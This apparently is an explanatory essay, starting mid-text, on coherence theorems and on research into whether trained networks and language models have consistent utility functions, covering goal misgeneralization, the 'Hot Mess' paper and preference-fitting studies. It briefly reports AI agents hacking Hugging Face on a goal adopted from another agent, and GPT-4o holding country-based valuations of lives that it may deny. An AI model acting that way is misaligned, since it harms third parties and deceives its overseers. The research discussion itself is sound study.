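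Here $V(s,t)$ is the value of state $s$ at time $t$, and $s'$ ranges over the states the agent can reach in one move. This is a simple form of the *Bellman equation*. An agent that stores the table will end up with a cookie without planning ahead if it always moves to the reachable state with the highest stored value.

Now suppose that a fault in training leaves an agent valuing a pizza with one move left at 1 instead of 3. With a carrot and two moves left, the agent values keeping the carrot at 2 and swapping it for a pizza at 1, so it keeps the carrot. It then swaps the carrot for a pizza on the last move and ends with a utility of 2 when it could have had 3.

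An engineer could find this fault by comparing neighbouring entries, without knowing the agent's final utilities. *Coherence of caches and agents* emphasizes that the equation is the same whatever those utilities are. Some networks learn values of this kind. In Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning, a network estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. The post concludes that if the values violate the equation, the agent doesn't maximize any utility function over final states. Strictly, this is too strong, because a small error may not change any choice. For example, if the faulty entry were 2.5 instead of 1, the agent would still get its cookie.

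The theorem is about choices and doesn't require stored values. Imagine an agent that can swap between a cookie, a pizza and a carrot at every move but always keeps what it has. It keeps the cookie when it could have the pizza and the pizza when it could have the cookie, so any utility function over final states that it maximizes must rate the two equally. By the same reasoning, it must rate the carrot equally too. Wentworth and Lorell prove that a policy maximizes only functions that rate all final states equally exactly when its inconsistent choices link all those states together. They don't show that such an agent loses anything, and an agent with gaps in its preferences may lose nothing.

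The proof requires that only final states have utility. If holding a pizza with one move left had a utility of −2, the faulty entry of 1 would be correct. Assigning suitable utilities to earlier states can make any policy optimal. The proof also fails when the agent is unsure what state it is in, as real agents usually are, though it does extend to approximately optimal agents.

The theorem therefore applies to agents that steer toward distant outcomes. A commenter on *A simple toy coherence theorem* asked why we should expect a superintelligence we build to come from this restricted set.

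### Do outcomes matter to the network?

In a recent discussion of Shah's essay, Yudkowsky answered that the reason lies in how developers train AI. He argued that almost any training environment that scores later outcomes will give low scores to strategies that go in circles, and that natural selection has similarly worked against such strategies in organisms.

Another participant replied that this argument combines two claims, that the agent cares about outcomes and that a highly competent agent that cares about outcomes will be dangerous. The coherence arguments bear only on the second claim. The first needs its own defence, which might come from how developers train their systems, competition between developers, or the carelessness of some developers.

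The most direct defence appeals to *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, in which a program checks the network's results. A network might spend hours working on software and get a reward of 1 if the finished code passes its tests and 0 if it doesn't. As in the toy theorem, the reward depends only on how the episode ends.

Long tasks make this pressure stronger. If each of 100 steps has a 1 percent chance of ruining the work, the network succeeds 37 percent of the time. Cutting the chance per step to 0.1 percent raises its success rate to 90 percent. Training that rewards only success therefore favours networks that keep working toward the same result and repair their mistakes. Developers have a strong incentive to train such networks, because customers will pay for agents that can finish long jobs.

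But this training pushes the network toward one result per episode, passing the tests. The reward doesn't depend on anything that happens after the tests run, and it is the same for any two programs that pass, however wasteful one of them is. It also doesn't require the network to make consistent trade-offs between tasks. A network could pursue each assigned task single-mindedly and still have no stable ranking of outcomes across tasks.

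The participant who separated the two parts described a pretend stock market run by teenagers who don't care about winning and only want the prices to show funny numbers like 666. Anyone who wanted the play money could make easy profits, and the teenagers wouldn't mind. Someone else replied that the teenagers would soon run out of money, leaving the market to traders who behave coherently. That is a fair point about markets, but it relies on a process that removes the teenagers. Whether training removes networks that care about things other than outcomes depends on what developers reward.

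Developers reward language models for outcomes, but they also train them to follow instructions and to have a certain character, and this training can score conduct directly. A commenter on *Coherence of caches and agents* gives the example of Bob, who wants to get out of debt eventually but also wants to act with honour at every step. The use of verifiable rewards is therefore good evidence that training makes networks pursue outcomes more, but poor evidence that it makes them care only about outcomes.

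### Reward and what the network learns to pursue

In a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that a network can earn nearly the highest possible reward on every training task without wanting reward or whatever the reward measures. Reward is a number the training program uses to change the network's weights. This makes the computations that led to the reward more likely to recur, and those computations need not include a representation of the reward.

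In experiments on *goal misgeneralization*, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which it had to reach a coin, which was always at the far right of the level during training. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end, still jumping skilfully over the obstacles. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward on every training level, so training could not use the reward to favour one over the other.

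The experiment shows that an agent can remain capable in new circumstances while failing to pursue what its designers rewarded. It doesn't show whether the agent had a different goal, such as reaching the end of the level, or had just learned a habit of moving right. To tell these apart, researchers would have to change the level again, for instance by putting the exit on the left.

Levine wrote in September 2026 that a theory that could predict an agent's effective utility function from its training would be an important advance. So nobody can yet predict from a network's training record what it will pursue in other settings.

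Language model agents can also take on a goal from their input. In July 2026, AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Levine, the goal of hacking the site came from another AI agent, not from any human, and hundreds of agents adopted it. If an agent's goal depends on the latest message it has read, a utility function meant to predict its choices has to depend on that message too.

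### How networks fail on long tasks

If training were turning networks into maximizers of the wrong thing, we might expect them to fail in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a paper from a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic.

The researchers gave a model the same question at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts. Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from each other. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance:

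$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}}$$

For programming tasks, a passed test counts as 1 and a failed test as 0. If a model passes a test in 27 runs out of 30, its average is 0.9 and its error is 0.1. That error consists of 0.01 squared bias and 0.09 variance, and dividing the variance by the error gives an error-incoherence of 0.9. A model that fails every time has an error-incoherence of 0. For a single test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate, so a model with a high figure can perform excellently. For many tests, the researchers add up the variances and the errors before dividing.

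They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion weights. These were leading models in the summer of 2025 but no longer are. The tasks included difficult science questions, 5,700 general knowledge questions, 500 programming problems, and questions on topics such as self-preservation. On one question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between the two answers on almost every attempt, but the researchers picked this example because its variance was among the highest.

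In every setting, error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Hägele and colleagues call this their most robust finding. But harder questions need longer reasoning, so difficulty may be responsible rather than length. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that sorting questions by reasoning length isn't enough to establish the conclusion. Hägele and colleagues partly address this concern by comparing longer-than-usual attempts at each question with shorter ones. Accuracy was similar in both groups, but error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer attempts. This doesn't prove that length causes error-incoherence, since a model may reason for longer when it is already confused.

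Raising a model's reasoning budget, which users can set, slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4, so the result also doesn't show that giving a model more time makes things worse. Averaging several answers reduced error-incoherence much more. With 320 answers per science question from o4-mini, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, while the bias stayed the same. If a model's error consists of 0.01 squared bias and 0.09 variance, averaging nine answers reduces the variance to 0.01 and error-incoherence from 0.9 to 0.5. An agent acting in the world usually can't average over repeated attempts, because it can't undo actions such as deleting a file.

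The results for model size are mixed. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were less incoherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed level or rose, and the trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks, from 47,000 to 5 million weights, to copy a procedure that steps toward the lowest point of a function. The larger networks ended closer to the target, but bias fell much faster with size than variance did. They seemed to learn the right target before they learned to reach it reliably.

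Error-incoherence differs from incoherence in the sense of the coherence theorems. If a trader goes from A to B to C and back to A on every run, and always ends with seven units when it should have ten, its error is all bias. Its error-incoherence is therefore 0, even though its choices fit no utility function over final holdings on which more money is better. Conversely, a maximizer that is indifferent between two wrong answers may pick between them at random, which adds variance without violating any axiom. The measurements therefore don't show whether a network's preferences contain cycles.

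RobertM, in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, similarly objects that a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as extremely incoherent even though it would hardly ever fail, while a rock would count as perfectly coherent. One of the paper's authors replied that the word had caused confusion, and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would describe the measure more precisely. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence" throughout. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies into a single figure.

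The paper also reports an older survey that did cover utility. Five people ranked 60 AI models, animals, humans and organizations by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence, including how well a single fixed utility function would explain their behaviour. The entities that the first group ranked as more intelligent tended to rank lower on coherence. This is weak evidence, because so few people took part and they ranked by impression. A large company may also look less coherent than a worm merely because it does more things.

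Hägele and colleagues give a general reason to doubt that training produces maximizers. Only a vanishingly small share of the ways a system's state could change over time optimize a fixed quantity, so we shouldn't expect to get a maximizer without considerable effort. RobertM replies in a post that systems that write grammatical English are just as rare, yet training produces them reliably. This seems right. Training is a directed search, so a property's rarity among all possible systems is weak evidence about whether training will find it. That depends on whether the property raises the score, and keeping to one aim raises the score on long tasks with checkable results.

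The paper's analysis allows for failures to become more systematic in the future. It splits bias into the gap between what the model does and what its training rewarded, and the gap between what the training rewarded and what the developers intended. The researchers believe the second gap was negligible for the tasks in the study. Where developers reward the wrong thing, they worry that greater capability would shrink both the variance and the first gap, leaving a model that reliably does what its training rewarded instead of what the developers intended.

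## Do language models' stated choices fit a utility function?

Since 2025, researchers have put thousands of either-or questions to language models and checked whether one utility function could account for the answers. The answers mostly fit a rough ranking of outcomes. In finer tests, where researchers ask about small improvements or exact prices, they find many inconsistencies.

### Turning answers into utilities

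Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, put together 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, a 10 percent fall in global poverty, and an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth. They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time, asked each model which it would prefer, and told it to answer only A or B. Models don't always give the same answer to the same question, and many favour whichever option comes first, so the researchers repeated the questions with the options in both orders and recorded how often the model picked each outcome.

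They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats an outcome's utility as slightly different each time a comparison comes up. Each outcome has a mean utility $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$, and its utility in any one comparison is a random draw from a bell curve with that mean and variance. The outcome with the higher draw wins. The probability that the language model picks $x$ over $y$ is therefore

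$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu(x)-\mu(y)}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x)+\sigma^2(y)}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 falls below $z$. Suppose two outcomes have means one apart and variances of 1. The difference between their draws then has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41. The probability is $\Phi(0.71)$, so the model should pick the better outcome 76 percent of the time.

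This claim is weaker than strict maximization, under which a system chooses at random only between outcomes it values equally. But data can still refute it. If a model picks X over Y 76 percent of the time and Y over Z 76 percent of the time, and all the variances are 1, it should pick X over Z 92 percent of the time. If it usually picks Z over X, no means and variances can reproduce all three rates. The fit also uses only two numbers per outcome, so 500 outcomes give it 1,000 numbers to fit choices among 124,750 possible pairs.

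Mazeika and colleagues found that the fit improved with capability, which they measured by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. More capable models also gave more decisive answers, which may explain part of the improvement. The researchers measured the fit with a logarithmic loss, which decisive answers can lower even if a model's rankings are no more consistent. That loss can't fall below about 0.67 if a model splits its choices 60 to 40 between two outcomes, but it can fall to 0.06 if the model picks one outcome 99 percent of the time.

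### Cycles and coarse rankings

A more direct test is to look for cycles, in which a model picks X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. Mazeika and colleagues drew random sets of three outcomes and estimated how often models' choices formed a cycle. The rate was below 1 percent in the largest models of early 2025. Random answers would form cycles 25 percent of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of answers to three comparisons are circular.

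So these models did have some ranking of the outcomes, but it could be quite coarse. Suppose a model sorted the 500 outcomes into five equal groups, from disasters at the bottom to great benefits at the top, and chose arbitrarily between outcomes in the same group. A cycle could then occur only if all three outcomes came from one group, which happens in 4 percent of random draws. A quarter of those draws would produce a cycle, or 1 percent of all draws. A low rate of cycles among very different outcomes is therefore weak evidence about choices between similar ones.

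Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, used options that were much more alike. They asked 12 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, to choose between investment portfolios without reasoning first. Each portfolio had an expected return between 2 and 18 percent and a standard deviation, a measure of how widely the return varies, between 10 and 55 percent. When one portfolio had a higher return and lower risk, all 12 models favoured it every time. Transitivity held well in this setting too, though not perfectly. When a model favoured X over Y and Y over Z, the researchers checked whether it also favoured X over Z. Four models always did. The lowest score was 0.857, for Claude 4.5 Haiku, which failed to favour X over Z in about one case in seven.

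A ranking fitted from forced choices is more useful if it also predicts answers to other kinds of question. Mazeika and colleagues tested this by asking models open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60 percent of the time.

With ten paintings to choose from, a rate of 60 percent would be far above chance. It also isn't clearly too low for the Thurstonian model, which doesn't predict that the option with the highest mean utility is always chosen. If two options have mean utilities half a unit apart and variances of 1, it predicts that the higher one is chosen 64 percent of the time. But the agreement doesn't show that the language model uses its utilities when it answers freely. The answers would match just as often if it named the most famous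 painting in both settings.

### Making one option a little better

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of choices is easy, and ask whether a model's preferences carry over to new cases. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, forming a seven-step ladder. They told it to vary quality rather than number, for instance by changing a poor generator to an excellent one instead of one generator to five. They kept 100 ladders after checks by people and GPT-5.5.

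Each model then chose between each version and the same 30 statements about other matters, 20 times per pair, with ten trials in each order. If a model picks a mediocre generator over a kayak, it should pick an excellent generator over the kayak at least as often. So the rate at which the model picks the version over a given statement should never fall from one step of a ladder to the next. Tracking this rate for each ladder and statement gives 3,000 curves per model. Across 16 model configurations, an average of 59.5 percent of curves never fell. The figure ranged from 10.1 percent for GLM-4.5 after only the first stage of training to 80.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning.

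The models agreed with the order of the ladders. When Ajayi and colleagues asked them to choose between two versions of the same outcome, the models picked the better one 97.3 percent of the time on average. The problem appears only when both versions are compared with a third option, which a test of direct improvements doesn't include.

The table gives the percentage of curves that never fell for the six models that the researchers tested both with and without reasoning:

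| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5 | 70.7 |

Reasoning helped all three GPT-5.4 models a great deal, but it helped two other models only slightly and lowered the score of GLM-4.5 Hybrid. Larger models didn't consistently score higher. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4 with or without reasoning, and Llama 3.1 with only 8 billion weights scored 60.0. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that training small models to imitate large ones may make the small models more coherent, but they did not test this.

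### How much of this is noise?

Twenty trials are too few for such a strict test if a model's answers vary at random. Suppose the true win rate is 0.50 at one step and 0.55 at the next. With 20 trials at each step, the better version will win fewer times than the worse one about 32 percent of the time. Even if the true rates rise from 0.05 to 0.95 in six equal steps, the recorded win rate will drop at least once about half the time.

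In this experiment, Ajayi and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens, to 0, so it always picked the most probable token. Most win rates came out near 0 or 1. This setting reduces noise but magnifies small differences. If the probability of picking the generator slips from 0.51 to 0.49 between two steps, the recorded win rate can drop from 1 to 0. The researchers describe a resampling check that could separate noise from genuine reversals, but they give no results for it.

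The test is also too lenient because it counts a flat curve as a pass. A model that always answers A, whatever the options, scores 10 in its 20 trials at every step, so it always passes.

Two other statistics help sort out these cases. Isotonic $R^2$ measures how closely the seven win rates fit the best curve that only rises or only falls. Win rates of 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.45, 0.75 and 0.90 fail the strict test because the fifth version won one trial fewer than the fourth, but their isotonic $R^2$ is above 0.99. The average in the experiment was 0.93, so most of the failing curves probably come close to only rising or only falling.

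The Jonckheere–Terpstra test checks whether the individual trials show a reliable upward trend, and 77.2 percent of curves passed it. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the best score on the strict test but the lowest pass rate on this one, at 58.0 percent. At least 22 percent of its curves therefore never fell but also showed no reliable rise. Some of these curves may be reasonable, since even the best generator may lose every time to a cure for a disease, but they are weak evidence that the model's preferences respond to small improvements.

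The GLM-4.5 network with the lowest strict score shows the opposite pattern, with an isotonic $R^2$ of 0.96 and a reliable upward trend in 87.4 percent of its curves. The researchers scored it from its token probabilities instead of its answers, which probably made exact ties rare and let tiny dips count as failures. They attribute its low score to a strong trend in the wrong direction, but this is hard to reconcile with the 87.4 percent, which includes only upward trends.

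Ajayi and colleagues also fitted a predictor to part of each model's choices and tested it on the rest. Its inputs were the step on the ladder and the opposing statement. Given one trial that the ladder's version won and one that it lost, the predictor assigned a higher probability of winning to the trial it won 91.8 percent of the time on average. With the steps shuffled, this fell to 66.4 percent. So the quality of an option affects the choices, even where the curve dips.

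A dip can also occur without a cycle. If the model picks a good generator over the kayak in 18 of 20 trials and an excellent one in 16, the curve falls, but the model still usually picks either generator over the kayak. A cycle would require the win rate to drop from above one half to below it.

Some dips may also come from the wording of the ladders. One check was whether each step changed only the intended property. Of 146 candidate ladders, 9 clearly passed, 22 clearly failed, and the researchers kept the 115 in between if they passed the other checks. At least 91 of the final 100 were therefore borderline on this check. Scores were especially low on religion and personal freedom, and the researchers suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training text. But the final set contained only one ladder on religion and three on personal freedom, too few to support that explanation.

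### Gambles

Testing *expected* utility requires gambles, so Mazeika and colleagues added lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. They fitted a utility to each lottery as they did to any other outcome. Suppose $100 has a fitted utility of 0.6 and receiving nothing has −0.4. An expected utility maximizer would value the lottery at the average of the two, 0.1, so a fitted value of 0.3 would be an error of 0.2. More capable models tended to have smaller average errors, with a correlation of −0.91 between capability and error.

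The error also shrank for events whose probabilities the model had to judge for itself, where it couldn't get the right answer just by multiplying numbers in the question. For example, the researchers compared the utility of a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028 with the average utility of individual candidates winning.

Even a small average error doesn't show that a model's choices obey the independence axiom. In the earlier example, the first choice is between a sure £3,000 and an 80 percent chance of £4,000, and the second is between a 25 percent chance of £3,000 and a 20 percent chance of £4,000. If £4,000 has a utility of 1, £3,000 a utility of 0.82 and nothing a utility of 0, the sure £3,000 is better than the 80 percent chance. The gambles in the second choice have expected utilities of 0.205 and 0.200, so an error of 0.01 in the value of one of them can reverse that choice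 and violate the axiom. To detect such violations, researchers need to ask about pairs of choices like these directly.

Mazeika and colleagues also checked whether models value a situation for what it is likely to lead to. In one of 20 examples, Bob has a 70 percent chance of promotion and a 30 percent chance of burning out and leaving if he works hard for the promotion. If he doesn't work for it, his chance of promotion is 20 percent. If promotion has a utility of 1 and burning out has a utility of −1, working hard should have a utility of 0.4 and not working for it −0.6. The fitted utilities came closer to this pattern in more capable models. With unrealistic probabilities, the pattern disappeared, which suggests that the models' answers reflected what usually causes what.

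Buchanan and Foster summarized each model's attitude to risk in one number. They assumed that the value of a portfolio is

$$V = \mu - \beta(\sigma^2 + \mu^2)$$

where $\mu$ now stands for the expected return in percent, $\sigma$ for the standard deviation, and $\beta$ for how strongly the model avoids risk. Take a portfolio with a return of 6 and a standard deviation of 10, and another with a return of 10 and a standard deviation of 30. Qwen3 8B, with a $\beta$ of 0.0031, values them at about 5.6 and 6.9 and should take the riskier one. Ministral 3 8B, with a $\beta$ of 0.0114, values them at about 4.4 and −1.4 and should take the safer one. All 12 models had a positive $\beta$, so all were averse to risk.

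For the seven models whose internal scores the researchers could read, the formula accounted for 89 to 98 percent of the variation in how strongly they favoured one portfolio over another. The formula is compact, and it could have failed to fit. But it covers only portfolios described by two numbers, and a rule of thumb that subtracts a penalty for risk would fit just as well without averaging utilities over outcomes.

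Further training can change fitted utilities. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B toward two chosen values of $\beta$, and its choices came to match them closely. Mazeika and colleagues trained the same model on the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 41.7 to 79.6 percent. A fitted utility function therefore describes one version of a network, and researchers have to refit it after further training.

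### Money now or later

Mazeika and colleagues also asked models to choose between $1,000 immediately and a different amount 1 to 60 months later, and used the answers to work out how much each model discounts money for each month of delay. Exponential discounting reduces the value by the same percentage every month. Hyperbolic discounting reduces it steeply at first and more slowly later, for instance by dividing an amount by $1 + 0.1t$ after $t$ months. GPT-4o's answers followed a hyperbolic curve closely and an exponential one poorly, and hyperbolic curves fitted better in more capable models. The researchers left out models whose answers gave no consistent curve.

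Hyperbolic discounting implies that preferences reverse as time passes. With the divisor above, $1,150 in two months is worth $958 today, so the model takes $1,000 now. If both payments are 24 months further off, the $1,000 is worth $294 and the $1,150 is worth $319, so the model prefers to wait. Two years later, when the $1,000 is due, the model switches to taking it. Exponential discounting never produces this reversal, because adding 24 months reduces both values by the same proportion.

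All the choices made on one day still fit a single utility function over dated payments. The conflict arises only if the agent chooses again later, when it could pay to undo its earlier decision. Every question in this experiment offered the $1,000 immediately, so the reversal is inferred from the shape of the curve rather than observed.

### Asking for amounts

A utility function that predicts choices under risk must capture how much better one outcome is than another, as well as which is better. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models report these differences consistently. They told six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, about a person's preferences for flights, apartments or hotels, then asked about money in two ways. They asked for the most the person would pay for an item. They also gave two items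 with their prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them.

Suppose a model says a person would pay up to $300 for a flight that costs $220, and up to $400 for a flight that costs $360. The person gains $80 from the first flight and $40 from the second, so the second would have to be $40 cheaper to be equally attractive. If the model gives a different figure when asked directly how much cheaper the second flight would have to be, its answers don't fit a single set of values.

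Ford and colleagues asked each question 15 times and found the set of values that best fitted the average answers. For every model, the average answers differed from this fit by more than chance would explain. The typical gap was 1.6 to 6.1 percent of the price for flights and apartments, but 18.9 to 44.9 percent for hotels. Hotels may not be harder in general, because the hotel questions covered only three rooms and followed a different pattern.

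The two kinds of question gave reliably different amounts in 20 to 42 of 48 comparisons, depending on the model, but reliably different answers about which offer was better in only one to six. The differences in amount often won't matter for a program that only picks the better of two offers, but they will matter for one that trades price against other goods.

The test assumes that an offer is worth the value of the item minus its price. This can fail for someone on a tight budget, and the most a traveller would pay for a room may depend on what else is available. Ford and colleagues also had no human answers for comparison, and people's stated prices are inconsistent too. The questions are about another person's preferences, so a model could have a consistent ranking of its own and still be bad at estimating what someone else would pay.

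Mazeika and colleagues derived amounts from choices instead of asking for them. They had GPT-4o compare outcomes involving different numbers of lives in different countries, and fitted a curve $U(N) = a \ln N + b$ for each country, where $N$ is the number of lives. From these curves they calculated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. They add that GPT-4o may deny any such preference if asked directly.

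An enormous exchange rate may reflect only a slight bias if $a$ is small, meaning that the model's choices hardly respond to the number of lives. If two countries have the same $a$, the exchange rate between them is $e^{d/a}$, where $d$ is the difference between their values of $b$. A rate of ten to one therefore requires a difference of 2.3 when $a = 1$, but only 0.23 when $a = 0.1$. One of the paper's rates for named individuals is $6.4 \times 10^{21}$, which is hard to take as a serious valuation.

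### Details that should not matter

Buchanan and Foster also offered models two identical portfolios labelled A and B. A model that responds only to return and risk should pick each label half the time. They scored an even split as 1 and always picking the same label as 0. Nine of the 12 models scored below 0.1. A bias toward one label does no harm when the portfolios are identical, but it can determine which of two nearly equal portfolios a model picks.

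They next added a third portfolio with a lower return and a higher risk than either of the original two. Under the standard model of noisy choice, this should not change the odds of choosing one original portfolio over the other. This condition is called the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, and is unrelated to the von Neumann–Morgenstern independence axiom, which concerns gambles. A score of 1 means the odds stayed the same, and 0.5 means they changed by a factor of three. The scores ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B.

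That range partly reflects how decisive the models are. The same change in return moves Gemma's internal scores roughly forty times as much as Llama's, so a disturbance equivalent to a small change in return will shift Gemma's odds much further. Measured as an equivalent change in return, the extra portfolio may not affect Gemma more than Llama. But for both models, the strength of a preference depends on an option that should be irrelevant.

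These failures are compatible with the checks that Mazeika and colleagues ran on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The researchers translated the questions into six other languages, introduced typing errors, changed the labels and the wording, and placed the questions after long software tasks, and the fitted utilities hardly changed. The failures have little effect on these results because averaging over both orders of the options removes most of the bias toward one label, and a few swaps between neighbouring outcomes barely affect a correlation across hundreds of very different ones. Ford and colleagues note that people's circular choices also cluster among options of nearly equal value.

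When two options are close, a model's single answer does not depend only on the options themselves. The average over both orders of the options comes much closer to depending only on them, but someone who uses a model to make one decision gets a single answer.

### Preferences that a forced choice can hide

These experiments provide the least evidence about completeness, the axiom that the coherence theorems assume. Mazeika and colleagues count more decisive answers as a sign of completeness. Buchanan and Foster measure how much probability a model puts on the permitted labels, and most models score near 1. Neither test can detect a preferential gap, like the one between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album, because a model that must answer A or B will pick one even if it prefers neither.

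Forced choices could still reveal a gap if researchers asked about the right set of options. Suppose a model nearly always picks an egg with a dollar over the egg alone, and an album with a dollar over the album alone, but splits its choices evenly between the egg and the album, whether or not either comes with a dollar. No Thurstonian fit can reproduce all of these choices. The even splits require the egg with a dollar to have the same mean as the album alone, and the album with a dollar to have the same mean as the egg alone. If the egg with a dollar has a higher mean than the egg alone, then the album alone must have a higher mean than the album with a dollar, which contradicts the model's preference for the album with a dollar.

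Ajayi and colleagues' ladders have nearly the right form, since they contain better and worse versions of the same outcome. A gap would appear as a win rate that stays near one half over several steps, even though the model reliably tells those steps apart when it compares them directly. Researchers would also have to check the two orders of the options separately, because a model that always answers A produces the same flat curve without having any preferences.

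## Does anything inside a trained network work as a utility function?

Utilities that predict a language model's choices may not correspond to anything inside the model. Researchers can check for a correspondence because they can record and change every number in a network while it runs. But they first need to know what would count as finding a utility function, and philosophers and economists disagree about that.

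### The billiard player's formulas

In a 1953 essay, the economist Milton Friedman argued that we could predict an expert billiard player's shots very well by supposing that he knows the formulas for the paths of the balls, judges the angles exactly by eye and does the calculations instantly. Nobody thinks he does this, but Friedman trusted the prediction because a player who couldn't get much the same results some other way would not be an expert. He thought economists could likewise treat firms as if they maximized their expected returns. On this "as if" view, an agent can be described as an expected utility maximizer even if it contains no utility function, just as the player can be described this way without knowing the formulas.

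The view works well while conditions stay the same. But if the table slopes slightly, a player who really calculates could add the slope to the formulas, whereas one who relies on habit will miss until he learns new habits. Networks would differ in the same way on tasks unlike those they were trained on.

The philosophers Franz Dietrich and Christian List argued in 2016 that preferences and beliefs are real mental states. They think we have the same kind of reason to believe in these states as in electrons, which is that our best theories refer to them. The philosopher Samir Okasha also prefers this realist reading for describing how people behave, but he holds that decision theory needs the "as if" reading when it prescribes how people should choose.

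An agent could have real utilities even if it often fails to maximize them. Elliott, in *A Representation Theorem for Frequently Irrational Agents*, treats utilities as ordinary degrees of desire and develops a theorem for agents that maximize expected utility only over a limited class of gambles. If such agents have utilities, a language model's inconsistent choices don't by themselves show that it has none.

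Daniel Dennett took a position between the "as if" view and realism. Taking what he called the *intentional stance* toward a system means predicting its behaviour by working out what it should do given the beliefs and desires it ought to have. Dennett holds that if this works reliably, the system really does have beliefs and desires, but they are patterns in its behaviour, and no separate component has to correspond to each. In one of his examples, a programmer complained that a rival's chess program thought it should get its queen out early. The complaint was accurate and useful to an opponent, even though no line of the program contained such a rule.

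By Friedman's standard, there is nothing to find beyond a utility function that predicts a network's choices. Dennett's standard requires the predictions to fit a pattern across the network's behaviour. A realist also wants to find a state inside the network that helps cause the choices.

### One set of choices, many mechanisms

Even with perfect predictions, a realist would not know what that state is. Zynda pointed out in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* (2000) that preferences that fit expected utility theory also fit an agent whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability. Such an agent maximizes something other than expected utility but makes the same choices.

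The walker with the umbrella can illustrate this. She gives rain a probability of 0.6, so taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it at home has 4. Now imagine a second walker who rates her confidence from 1 for impossible to 10 for certain. Her confidence is 6.4 that it will rain and 4.6 that it won't. These add up to 11, which is more than certainty, so they don't behave as probabilities do. To value an option, she subtracts 1 from her confidence in each kind of weather, multiplies by the utility of the result, and adds up. The umbrella scores 5.4 × 5 + 3.6 × 5 = 45, and leaving it scores 5.4 × 0 + 3.6 × 10 = 36. If $p(s)$ is the first walker's probability for a state $s$ of the weather, and $b(s) = 9p(s) + 1$ is the second walker's confidence, then for any option

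$$\sum_s \big(b(s) - 1\big)\,u(s) \;=\; 9\sum_s p(s)\,u(s)$$

The second walker's scores are always nine times the first walker's, so the two always make the same choice.

Elliott also points out that representation theorems show that an agent's utilities are unique only relative to an assumed rule for combining them with beliefs. Different theorems assume different rules, and one rule includes a separate function for the agent's attitude to risk. Meacham and Weisberg, in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, conclude that we can't learn from representation theorems what degrees of belief and utilities are.

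*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, a draft by Elliott, says that realists owe an answer to this question. One possible answer is that the second walker is just the first in different notation, as Fahrenheit and Celsius can describe the same temperature. This seems right in the umbrella case, because one scale converts exactly into the other.

Other mechanisms differ by more than notation. Suppose one network stores a utility for each of 100 outcomes, another stores 4,950 answers, one for each pair, and the two answer every question about those outcomes alike. Lowering one stored utility in the first network can change any of the 99 comparisons involving that outcome at once, whereas an engineer would have to edit the second network's answers one by one. This suggests that realists could say a quantity inside a network works as a utility if raising or lowering it for an outcome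 shifts the network's choices about that outcome in many different situations, and shifts them more when the outcome is more probable.

### Values that engineers built in

Some programs meet this standard by design. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess by playing against itself. For each position, its network outputs a set of probabilities for the next move and a value between −1 and 1. The value estimates the result of the game, with a win counted as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. If a position leads to a win 60 percent of the time, a draw 30 percent and a loss 10 percent, its correct value is its expected utility, 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5.

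A separate search program tries sequences of moves and averages the network's values for the positions they lead to. It spends more time on moves with high averages and plays the move it has explored most. If an engineer reversed the sign of every value, the search would favour positions it now avoids.

But the engineers chose what a win, a draw and a loss are worth, and they wrote the search that acts on the values. Training supplied only the estimates. For a language model to work this way, training would also have to produce the outcome values and the search.

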